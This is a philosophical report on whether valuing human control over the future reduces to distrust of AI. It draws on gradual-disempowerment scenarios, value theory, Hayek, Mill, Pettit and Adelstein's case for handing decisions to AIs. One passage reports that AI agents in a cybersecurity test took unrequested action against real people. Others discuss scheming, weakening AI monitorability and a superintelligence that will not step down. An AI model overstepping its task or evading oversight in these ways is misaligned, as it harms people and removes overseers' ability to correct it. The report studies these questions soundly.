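# Whether Valuing Human Control over the Future Is Only Distrust of AI

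## What would it mean for the wish for human control to be only distrust?

Human control over the future means that people, rather than artificial intelligence (AI) systems, decide where civilisation goes. Software already makes some decisions that people used to make, in trading, logistics and product recommendation, and many researchers think AI systems may take over much more important ones. A lot of people dislike that prospect and want humanity to decide its own course, even with a very capable adviser available.

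Distrust of AI is the obvious explanation for wanting humans to control the future. AI systems make mistakes, can behave oddly in conditions their makers did not foresee, and may pursue aims nobody intended. Anyone who worries about these things has good reason to keep large decisions in human hands. But if distrust is the whole explanation, the wish for human control should disappear once the distrust does. Someone who knew for certain that an AI was competent, reliable and well-meaning would have no more reason to insist on human control than an airline passenger has to insist on flying the plane. The alternative is that part of the wish would remain, because humanity's deciding its own future has some value however good the AI is.

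In this report, self-authorship means humanity deciding its own future rather than receiving one that something else has chosen. A trustworthy AI is a hypothetical system that is competent, reliable and well motivated, and the people concerned fully know that it is.

### What losing control could look like

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control than the familiar picture, in which AI systems suddenly outmanoeuvre human institutions and seize power. On its account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and shop, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, both reasons weaken. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that drop it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits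 has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

This could end in what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to get food, land and energy in a nominally rich economy. It could also end in relative disempowerment, where people stay prosperous through capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In that case, growth looks excellent and quality of life need not fall below today's. They still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses.

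Relative disempowerment matters most here, because the other case, in which people starve, is objectionable without any theory of self-authorship. But relative disempowerment, as described, doesn't isolate the loss of control, because people also lose a great deal when the AI-run economy ends up spending most of its resources on projects of no use to them.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) helps isolate the loss of human control by separating domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. For example, Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and a good society while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He mostly sets aside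 how bad this would be, but points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democratic public losing it, though both would count as a loss of human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), an essay on the personal site beren.io, grants that losing control to AI would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but notes that almost no individual has that viewpoint. Most people throughout history have controlled nothing larger than their own affairs, and an AI-managed world might feel much the same to them. If that is right, an ordinary person who wants humanity to stay in charge can hardly be protecting their own influence, which is already close to zero. The wish would have to be about either safety or something people hold in common.

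People disagree about how likely any of this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and Bales calls the case for the most radical kinds of disempowerment speculative. Whatever the likelihood, one can still ask what would be missing from a world where people are contented but no longer control the future.

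### Is control only a means to safety?

Most writing on the subject takes for granted what control is for. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature and found that "loss of control" frequently means losing control of the AI itself, and that authors often leave control undefined. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

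Their definition of self-authorship has two parts, setting goals and achieving them, and a trustworthy AI would affect each differently. Self-authorship would stay largely intact as long as people set the goals, whatever the AI did to achieve them, but it would be lost if the AI set the goals, however kindly. The contested case is this second kind of handover, in which humans transfer high-stakes decisions to AI, whether or not they could later take them back.

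Among the writers Chin and colleagues discuss is the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who in 2022 challenged the habit of treating control over AI as good and its loss as bad. He observed that writers on AI present control mainly as a means to safety, and he asked whether the avoidance of bad effects is really all that people value in it. (His own answer is that some control over AI may be a form of self-control.)

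Recent work on human control still focuses mostly on how AI might go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) analyses loss of control in terms of AI systems' capabilities and their propensity to use them against human intentions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) justifies human control chiefly by the wrong decisions an AI might otherwise make in driving, medicine or the courts, though it adds that human responsibility is at stake too. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) goes furthest. It argues, on grounds meant to be independent of moral and political values, that someone must be ready to step in when evidence emerges that the AI is mistaken. This argument is sensible for fallible machines, but it gives no reason for human control when people know the AI is not mistaken.

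### Instrumental, final and constitutive value

Discussing Nyholm's question requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that helping meets their needs, which is good because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask why pleasure is good, but if we keep asking such questions, eventually we can only answer that something just is good.

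Everything earlier in such a chain has instrumental value, which is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. People want a bus ticket, for example, only so that they can ride the bus. The thing at the end of the chain has final value, which is value for its own sake. Enjoying a song is an example, since most people who enjoy one would find it odd to be asked what the enjoyment is for.

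A third category, constitutive value, matters at least as much here. It is the value a thing has as a necessary part of some other good. For example, someone who copies a crossword's answers from the back page ends up with the same filled grid as someone who worked them out, but has not solved the puzzle. Working out the answers is what solving consists of, not a separate step that leads to it.

Writers on AI often say "intrinsic" or "terminal" where this vocabulary uses "final", and *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, treats the two words as synonyms. "Intrinsic" can mislead. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012; the essay dates from 1983), the philosopher Korsgaard argued that valuing a thing for its own sake is different from locating its value in its internal features. A standard illustration is the pen with which Abraham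 Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Some philosophers think it is valuable for its own sake but because of its history, so an identical pen from the same box would not do. Self-authorship would have to be valuable in a similar way, since two futures could match in every detail of how people live and differ only in their history, namely who chose them.

It also means that one well-known test for final value is a poor fit. G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher, proposed imagining a thing existing alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Imagining Lincoln's pen this way leaves out its connection to Lincoln, which is what sets it apart from any other pen.

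### Four kinds of reason

With these distinctions in hand, reasons for human control sort into four kinds.

The first kind of reason is doubt that the AI will avoid mistakes, that it will keep behaving as it does now, or that its motives are good. These doubts make up distrust.

Deciding also gives people practice, and people who don't decide may lose the skill or never acquire it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found users who asked it, over fifty or a hundred exchanges, for the exact words of their romantic messages. These users sent the messages nearly verbatim and came back for more without learning to write their own. This failure to develop the skill would be a concern even if the messages were excellent. Not every lost skill matters, though. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets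 how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is no less empowered.

A third kind of reason treats control as part of another good, usually achievement or responsibility, in the way that working out the clues is part of solving a crossword. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, starts from the idea that whether an outcome resulted from someone's choice can make a crucial difference to how we judge that person. A generation that ended poverty by its own decisions would deserve credit for it, whereas one that received the same result from an AI would merely have been fortunate. There is a dispute about how to describe such cases. Pellegrino, replying to the political philosopher Ian Carter, argues that freedom is only an enabler, meaning that certain actions lose their value when people do not perform them freely, but the freedom adds no value of its own. The dispute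 matters little here, because on either description value disappears when people stop choosing.

Last comes control for its own sake, with no further good behind it.

The claim that human control is only instrumentally valuable differs from the claim that the wish for it is only distrust. Doubts about the AI are instrumental reasons, since they recommend human control as protection against bad results, but not all instrumental reasons are doubts. A parent who could tie a four-year-old's shoes better and faster may still let her do it so that she learns. Similarly, someone could hold that human control has no value beyond its effects, yet think that even a perfectly trustworthy AI should leave many decisions to humans because people learn by making them. That person would value control only instrumentally, but not only out of distrust. Showing that the wish is only distrust therefore requires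 ruling out reasons based on how making decisions affects the people who make them, as well as the two non-instrumental kinds of reason.

### The equal-outcomes comparison

One way to test whether human control has non-instrumental value is to compare it with AI control while holding every other result the same. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, gives an everyday version of this comparison. One person buys insurance but could have gone without it, while another has to buy it. Both end up with the same policy at the same price. If the first person's situation is still better, it must be because that person had a choice.

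"Every other result" has to include how deciding affects people's skills, confidence and knowledge. Otherwise the comparison would confuse the value of self-authorship with the value of education. The residue is whatever value human control keeps when outcomes are equal. It can come only from control being part of another good or being valuable for its own sake.

Some numbers help. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a failed one 0. Humans left to themselves reach the good future with probability 0.70. The AI reaches it with probability *a*. Write *r* for the residue. Human control is then worth 0.70 × 100 + *r*, AI control is worth 100*a*, and human control comes out ahead when

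70 + *r* > 100*a*.

With *r* = 0, the preference switches to the AI once *a* passes 0.70. With *r* = 5, it switches at 0.75, so people would accept a chance of a good future up to five percentage points lower to keep control. With *r* = 40, it never switches, because human control scores 110 and even a perfect AI scores only 100. The equal-outcomes comparison sets *a* at 0.70, where both sides score 70 before *r* is added, so any remaining preference must be *r*.

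The *a* in the formula is the AI's real chance of success, but people act on the chance they believe it has. Suppose someone turns down an AI whose real chance is 0.90. That person's *r* may be above 20, or it may be zero and the person may believe the AI's chance is 0.60. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which is true, and this is much of what makes the subject difficult.

The sum also includes the residue *r* whether humans succeed or fail. That suits valuing control for its own sake better than valuing it as an achievement, because an achievement requires success. If the residue counts only in good futures, human control is worth 70 + 0.7*r*, and the tipping points drop from 0.75 to 0.735 for *r* = 5 and from "never" to 0.98 for *r* = 40. Moore would have been suspicious of the addition in either case, because he held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of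 the values of its parts. Steering oneself into a catastrophe is a plausible example. The formula helps keep track of what is being claimed, but its numbers are invented.

Three hypotheses follow.

**No residue.** Here *r* = 0, and with results equal it makes no difference who decides. Gustafsson defends something close to this for individual choice, by trying to show that the opposite assumption contradicts itself. Add a third option to his example, getting the same insurance free. Sensible people differ over whether to buy insurance or go without, but no sensible person refuses the free policy. Now suppose freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake:

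1. A choice between buying and going without offers more valuable freedom than compulsory purchase.
2. Extra options never make the freedom on offer worse, so having all three is at least as good as having those two.
3. Options that no sensible person would take add nothing, so having all three is no better than getting the free policy with no choice at all.
4. It follows that the free policy with no choice offers more valuable freedom than compulsory purchase.

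But neither of those situations contains any freedom of choice, so neither can offer more of its value than the other. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. The philosopher Thomas Hurka disputes the third step, since he thinks extra options add value even when they are clearly worse. The argument also concerns only the value of having options. Authorship might still matter when there is only one sensible option, just as people want to solve a crossword themselves even though it has a single correct solution.

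**A residue that better results can outweigh.** Here *r* is above zero but modest, like the 5 in the example. On this view, self-authorship is one real good among others, and a sufficiently superior AI would justify giving it up. Someone who holds this view has to say how large *r* is, which is much harder than saying it exists.

**A residue that no results can outweigh.** At *r* = 40, no result outweighs the residue, but only because humans in the example are already doing fairly well. If their chance of success falls to 0.50, the preference flips at *a* = 0.90. Any finite *r* can be outweighed if human prospects are poor enough and the prize is large enough. A residue that can never be outweighed has to be what philosophers call a "higher" good, meaning that any amount of it is better than any amount of the lower one. W. D. Ross seems to have ranked virtue above pleasure in this way. Ranking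 self-authorship above welfare in the same way means accepting any amount of avoidable suffering to keep it, and a defender of the third hypothesis has to be willing to say so.

### What people want and what is worth wanting

Each of these hypotheses can be about psychology or about value. People might give up five points of expected benefit to stay in charge, but whether they should is a separate question. People insist on driving out of habit or pride, or because they overrate their own driving, and a wish for control that comes from such motives is not evidence about whether control is worth having. One long-standing philosophical analysis identifies the valuable with what it is fitting to value, which means people can value the wrong things.

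People may also happily give away something worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or value judgements, or that led the user to hand over value-laden decisions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users who sent feedback gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may expose a weakness in short-term ratings or reflect a robust human desire to defer. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and they concern personal matters such as relationships, which are far removed from the fate of civilisation. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted for them, writing that "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their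 own intuition.

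## Which reasons for human control would a trustworthy AI remove?

Human control can be a safeguard even when humans govern badly. They start wars, put off slow problems and often vote on matters they know little about, but other people usually notice their mistakes, and later governments can undo many of them. Handing the large decisions to an AI gives up this means of correction, and works only if the AI decides well, has good aims and keeps them, and nobody else gets control of it.

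A person could be fairly confident about each of these and still reasonably refuse. Suppose she gives each a 90% chance, treats the four as independent, and expects disaster if any one fails. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is below humans' 70% chance of reaching a good future in the earlier example. At 95% each, it rises to 81%, and the AI becomes the better choice. So the instrumental case for human control can be strong even when each doubt is weak, and answering one doubt may change very little.

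A trustworthy AI, by definition, meets every criterion for trust. But terms like "competent" and "reliable" are broad, and some reasons for human control disappear only if those terms are interpreted strictly.

### Competence and motives

Decisions about where civilisation goes depend partly on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how much to sacrifice for people who do not exist yet. The competence that matters most here is good judgement on such questions, rather than beating people at tasks with known answers. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what it would take to leave AI safety work and strategy to AIs. The requirements include good judgement where feedback is poor or missing, and skill at messy, philosophical work. An AI that was superb at engineering but had poor moral judgement would not qualify.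 Removing the doubt about competence therefore requires assuming that the AI has good judgement about ends as well as means. If it lacks good judgement about ends, people should go on setting the goals and let the AI pursue them.

The usual doubt about an AI's motives is that it might be scheming, which means behaving well only until it can safely stop. A trustworthy AI must have the aims it appears to have, but those could be to bring about what people want now, what they would want after long reflection, or what is objectively good, if anything is. Someone who loves wild landscapes could fully believe that an AI will do what is objectively best and still dread the result, because that might mean covering the landscapes with solar panels. She still has this reason to want human control unless a trustworthy AI must, by definition, also care about what people actually care about.

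### Staying trustworthy

An AI with good aims today might lose them when its developers retrain it, or fail to pass them on when it builds a successor. The decisions in question run for centuries, so a long line of AIs has to be reliable. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing its good aims on intact, the chance of them surviving seventy generations would be about 50%. Redwood Research hopes that AIs will start out good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned (closer to the aims people meant them to have), so that early flaws shrink instead of piling up. Its post tentatively gives AIs with a good start a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, but grants that such a start may be very hard to achieve. The doubt about reliability goes away only if the line of AIs does correct itself in this way.

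Even a perfectly good AI may have a controller who isn't good. In the comments on a 2026 essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, one reader argued that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. They could build a virtuous AI, wait for society to hand it power, and then change it. Making the AI more virtuous would not help, because the controller would overwrite its virtue. Removing this reason for human control therefore requires assuming both that the AI is good and that nobody can retrain or coerce it. Someone who refuses a handover on these grounds is mostly distrusting other people. The same worry is an equally strong reason not to leave the future to whichever few humans happen to be in charge.

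### Knowing that it is trustworthy

All of this could be true of an AI without anyone knowing. A patient should not drink from an unlabelled bottle, even if it happens to contain the right medicine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides oversight of AI systems into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that the quality of this oversight will determine how far people can trust AI.

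Present systems are far from meeting the stipulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people that their task did not call for.

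The definition of a trustworthy AI assumes that the problem has been solved. A thought experiment can do that, but this may be its largest assumption. Unlike the other assumptions, which are about the AI and its surroundings, this one is about what people have managed to find out.

### Correcting mistakes and keeping options open

If the AI is competent but not perfect, people might still catch some of its mistakes. Whether they should have a veto depends on how often they would use it wrongly. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and a human panel spots two of the five bad ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the veto helps only if the panel blocks fewer than two of the 95 good decisions. If the AI gets 999 of 1,000 right and the panel catches the one bad decision, the veto does more harm than good once the panel wrongly blocks two others. So this reason for human control weakens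 as the AI improves, and may disappear well before the AI is perfect. It lasts longest for irreversible decisions, where one good catch can outweigh many needless delays.

Irreversible decisions are also dangerous because nobody is sure what is good. Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery or torture, and a generation that made its values permanent would preserve its errors too. Redwood Research therefore wants AIs to deal with urgent risks while humans keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

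But keeping the future open is different from keeping humans in control. Humans can close off options as firmly as an AI could, and an AI that shared our uncertainty would have the same reason to avoid irreversible steps. If the AI is at least as cautious as people are, the value of keeping options open is no longer a reason to prefer human control. An exception is when how good a future is depends on what people come to want for themselves, because even a very cautious AI could not settle that without them.

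### Hayek on ignorance

Liberals have often defended freedom by appealing to what people know about their own lives. The legal scholar Sunstein contrasts the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, who stressed what choosers know, with the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed what planners cannot know. An AI might well defeat Mill's argument by knowing people better than they know themselves. One commenter at Forethought doubts this. He writes that strangers keep telling him why he voted for Brexit and they are all wrong, so he cannot see how a superintelligence could work out his values from that vote. It could ask him, but asking works less well for wants that people don't have yet, and Hayek's argument is largely about those.

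Hayek set out this argument in chapter 2 of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), in passages that also appeared as an article, *The Case for Freedom* (1960), from the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group. He argues that even the wisest person has only a tiny part of the knowledge that a civilisation uses, much of which sits in habits, skills and tools. Since we rarely know who knows best, we do better to let many people try different things and keep what works. Nobody can tell in advance which freedoms will prove useful, so society has to grant them generally, including to people who will use them badly. A freedom that one person in a million uses may do more good than one that everybody uses. Goals develop in the same way, starting with a few people and sometimes spreading to most.

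Hayek's argument for liberty depends largely on human ignorance. He wrote that if people were omniscient, and knew their future wants as well as everything that affects their present ones, "there would be little case for liberty". He added that if we knew how people would use their freedom, the case for it would mostly disappear.

An AI cleverer than any human might still not be omniscient in this sense, since Hayek did not think planners failed because they were stupid. To be omniscient, the AI would have to collect knowledge that people use but cannot state, and foresee discoveries and desires that do not exist yet. Hayek also thought that liberty makes complete foresight impossible. If he was right, an AI could have complete foresight only about people who were already unfree. An AI that was not omniscient would have Hayek's reasons for leaving people free to experiment, and a trustworthy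 one would act on them.

This supports self-authorship less than it may seem to. Hayek defended the freedom of individuals and groups to try things, and he opposed giving any single body the power to stop them. He was wary of majorities too, because a majority can act only on what people have already tried and agreed about. A worldwide vote on humanity's future would do badly by his standard, while many AIs trying rival approaches might do quite well.

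### Does freedom matter only because people are ignorant?

A 2017 article on the economics website Econlib praises Hayek's chapter but argues that he "badly overstates" the point, because there would still be a strong case for freedom even if everybody knew all their future wants and exactly how they would use their freedom.

Ian Carter, whom Pellegrino was answering, offers one account of what that case might be. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he explains his view that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that having more of it is worth something regardless of what the particular options are good for. The freedom to see a doctor has specific value, because seeing a doctor is good for one's health. But people also care how free they are overall, as when they call one country freer than another, and Carter argues that this makes sense only if freedom has non-specific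 value too.

The source of non-specific value determines whether it depends on ignorance. Hayek argues that society has a reason to want more freedom in general because nobody knows which freedoms will lead to progress. Non-specific value from this source depends on ignorance, because an omniscient being could pick out the useful freedoms and drop the rest without losing anything.

Freedom can also matter as part of some other good, and an AI's knowledge then makes less difference. Suppose an AI knows for certain that Ana will choose to be a nurse, so it closes off every other career. She still becomes a nurse, but she did not choose nursing over medicine. If making that choice is part of what makes her life her own, she has lost something even though the AI's prediction was correct. Carter goes further and holds that freedom is valuable as such, apart from anything it leads to or forms part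 of. If so, its value does not depend on what anyone knows.

Gustafsson's insurance argument and Pellegrino's *The importance of liberty is not in its value* both challenge the view that freedom has this last sort of value. If freedom is only an enabler, as Pellegrino holds, an AI that left every worthwhile action open would take nothing important away.

But even if Carter is right, the value he describes lies in the options that individuals have, and an AI that governed the world could leave them with more options than they have now. One reader at Forethought observed that people might live freer lives under a "benevolent Emperor Claudius" than they do today. So non-specific value can remain even given omniscience and still not support humanity's control over its future.

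### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill calls it a pernicious mistake to say, as was common in his day, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good monarch. In chapter 3 he grants, for the sake of argument, that the monarch would make good laws, appoint the best people and see justice done. He points out that this concedes a lot, because such a monarch would have to be all-seeing, with detailed knowledge of every district and enough time to attend to them all. An AI running in a million copies might be able to do this, though no king could.

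Even then, Mill argues, the result would be one superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Few people take the trouble to think when it will change nothing. They would still use their wits in daily business, and some would study science for pleasure, but the public would know and care little about larger matters. Their sympathies would narrow too, because a person with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. Mill even thought that a good despotism did more harm than a bad one in a civilised country, because it weakened people's energies more. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

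Like a parent's reason for letting a child tie her own shoes, this reason is instrumental but does not depend on distrusting whoever is in charge. Making the AI wiser or kinder would not remove it, and might make the problem worse by giving people even less cause to pay attention.

To remove Mill's reason, the AI would have to cultivate active people while still ruling them. Mill doubted that any despot could do this for long. If a ruler permitted a free press, local self-government and elected councils, the public would form its own opinions, and sooner or later most people would oppose something he did. The ruler would then have to give way and stop being a despot, crush the opposition, or face a permanent conflict he was bound to lose. Mill thought that any education that aims to produce more than machines also eventually makes people claim control of their own actions. His example was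 the Jesuits, who had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy.

A trustworthy AI would escape part of this dilemma. Mill's public turns against its ruler because all governments displease many people, and people who know that the AI is right have less to be displeased about. That leaves his claim that people with developed abilities want to use them. The AI could let them do so by leaving real decisions to people. But a decision is real only if people can get it wrong, so the AI would have to accept some worse results for the sake of what people gain by deciding. Mill's argument then shows that a good AI would give much of its power back, but not that nobody should give it power in the first place.

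His factual premise is also open to question. If each citizen's tiny share of power in a large democracy is enough to keep people's minds active, running a school, business or town under an AI government might be enough too.

### Adelstein's case for handing over

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. His conditions for this cover much of what is discussed above. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They must be good at philosophy and willing to revise their values rather than lock them in. Their preferences must be stable, which he says is not true of current models. Before they take over most decisions, they must be immensely more intelligent than people and must have proved themselves, first on smaller jobs,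 such as running a company, and then in a period when people make the big decisions in consultation with them.

Adelstein expects AIs like these to be more virtuous than people, because their designers can aim at virtue and evolution did not. He also expects them to be cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Much of his case concerns moral error. Nearly every past society did things that now look appalling, so ours probably does too, and he thinks reflective AIs would be less likely to make such mistakes.

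Adelstein gives two objections to keeping humans in charge and having the AI advise them. The first is that a chess beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve them. He also thinks people would ignore the advice that mattered most. If an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was an enormous moral problem, most would carry on as before, much as people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. This second objection is more important because it means that human control can make outcomes worse even when nobody doubts the AI's honesty or wisdom. It also shows how demanding his position is, since some of the benefit would come from the AI doing things that people had heard the case for and still refused to do.

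Many of the objections are about whether anyone could tell that an AI had met the conditions. Philosophers disagree about ethics, so there is no agreed set of answers to test an AI against. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein gives a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his proposals is for philosophers to train AIs somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, which would then assess the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Another proposal, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build AIs that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for a Forethought podcast, was sceptical that the chain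 of assessments would work as well as it needs to. Adelstein grants that methods that work in checkable fields may not work in ethics, where finding the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He still expects that an AI that had not solved ethics would make better decisions than people do.

To prevent power grabs, Adelstein suggests that governments act on a plan only when the leading AIs from rival companies all agree on it, while investigators check for collusion. One reader at Forethought replied that a few conspirators could manipulate all the models. Adelstein responded to worries about capture by saying that an AI under a corporation's influence would presumably not be virtuous, so he would not want to hand control to it. This fairly defends his conditions for a handover, but it offers no protection against someone who changes the AI afterwards.

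Another worry is that people could never reverse a decision to hand control to AI. Adelstein sees no obvious reason why human control that may later pass to AI is safer than AI control that may later pass to humans, and if the handover comes early, he wants a legal process for reversing it. But people can hand over control whenever they like, whereas they could get it back from a far more intelligent AI only if it were willing. In a critique requested by one reader at Forethought, an AI similarly argued that no law could compel such a system to step down. A trustworthy AI would step down if it had promised to, so this objection also depends on distrust of AI.

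Some people fear that AIs would reach moral conclusions that humans find alien. Adelstein replies that human values, if left alone, will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway, drifting towards whatever values spread most easily, and that locking them in would be worse. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide how to use everything beyond it. One reader at Forethought questioned why an AI aligned with human values would adopt the true morality if it is very different from those values.

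The remaining objection is that a handover would disenfranchise humanity, however good the AI was. Adelstein answers that digital minds, meaning AIs with experiences and interests of their own, may come to vastly outnumber humans, so excluding them from power would disenfranchise far more beings. He adds that the stakes could outweigh the loss in any case. He also finds it plausible that taking part in democracy has only instrumental value, since societies already leave most decisions to elected representatives and do not let children vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. He acknowledges that he cannot cover the literature on this point adequately. If he is wrong, people would still have a reason to turn down an AI that met all his conditions.

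## Are people unfree under an AI that would never harm them?

Freedom may be a reason to value human control even over a trustworthy AI. Such an AI could be so much more capable than people that it could stop them from doing almost anything, even if it never would. Some philosophers think living under such a power makes people unfree. Others reply that this concern is still a form of distrust, because nobody needs to worry about a power that its holder will certainly never use.

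### The kindly master

The first view belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he explains that the Romans thought having a master made people unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. Such a slave might spend every day as he likes, so he would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. But he does everything by permission, which his master could withdraw tomorrow.

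Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, or nearly at will, whether or not anyone uses it. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misleading the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics. If the employer lets the worker say anything at election time, the worker has plenty of latitude, but Pettit would not call it liberty, because it ultimately depends on the employer's will.

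Almost everybody has some power over somebody else's choices, so Pettit adds a limit. Domination is a serious complaint when it affects the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Protection for these liberties can be imperfect, but it must pass what he calls the eyeball test: people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Law provides most of the protection, but a rich person's fear of being shunned may sometimes be enough to protect others.

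People can be dominated without knowing it. If a woman learns years later that someone could have interfered with her basic liberties at will, Pettit holds that she was less than fully free at the time, even though no one interfered and she felt free. The state can also interfere with citizens without dominating them, provided they control its laws. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, therefore describes freedom from domination as both more and less than freedom from interference.

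### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once remarked that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's work to argue that this would be a disaster even if the machines were devoted owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
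2. Anyone who wants freedom has to reject domination, whatever its source.
3. Anyone who rejects domination has to reject the existence of a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligent AI ever exists.

The third step rests on two further claims, that anything able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us and that a friendly superintelligence would have this ability. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when the people affected have no reliable way of controlling it, even if it is wise and fair.

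Sparrow considers several ways friendliness might solve the problem. The simplest is that the AI would interfere only when this was good for us. He answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Pettit had already made a similar point about paternalism, in which one person acts on his own view of another's interests. The AI's view of our interests might be much better than ours, but we would still have no control over how it acted on that view.

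Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service working for a legislature. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it listens to them and they can stop it when it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that refused to give up power, so whether it consulted them would also be its choice.

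*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal power to override a superintelligence would be worth little if nobody had the practical ability to use it. Republicans usually recommend redesigning an institution that dominates people, but redesign does not help when the domination comes from the gap in capability.

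Sparrow's last case is an AI that is guaranteed never to act against us. If the guarantee is only that the AI will never want to harm us, he thinks we remain unfree, because "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could", though he admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits. If the AI could not act against us, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to, our freedom would be safe. But he doubts that such a system would be a real agent, or that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also points out that fixed motives would be dangerous if they contained a mistake about our interests.

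The last two doubts are about engineering, and assuming a trustworthy AI removes them. The doubt about agency looks weak. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. So on Sparrow's own account, people could be free under a superintelligence if its good motives were fixed firmly enough. Their freedom would then depend on whether the AI cannot want to harm anyone or just never will, and they might never be able to tell which.

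Sparrow also thinks that we would fail the eyeball test. We could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and we would have reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed. We might live in fear of our luck running out and find it hard to make plans. These are all worries about what the AI might do, so they are forms of distrust. People would have no reason to flatter an AI if they knew it would treat them well anyway. Sparrow treats pandering and fear as signs of a deeper problem, being at another's mercy. For his argument to work against a trustworthy AI, being at another's mercy has to be bad even when it leads to neither pandering nor fear.

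### Is domination only a risk?

Ian Carter, who holds that freedom has value as such, thinks that the deeper condition is not a separate kind of unfreedom. He and Matthew Kramer defend negative freedom, the absence of obstacles that other people create. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) stresses that their dispute with republicans is about what freedom means, not the policies republicans recommend.

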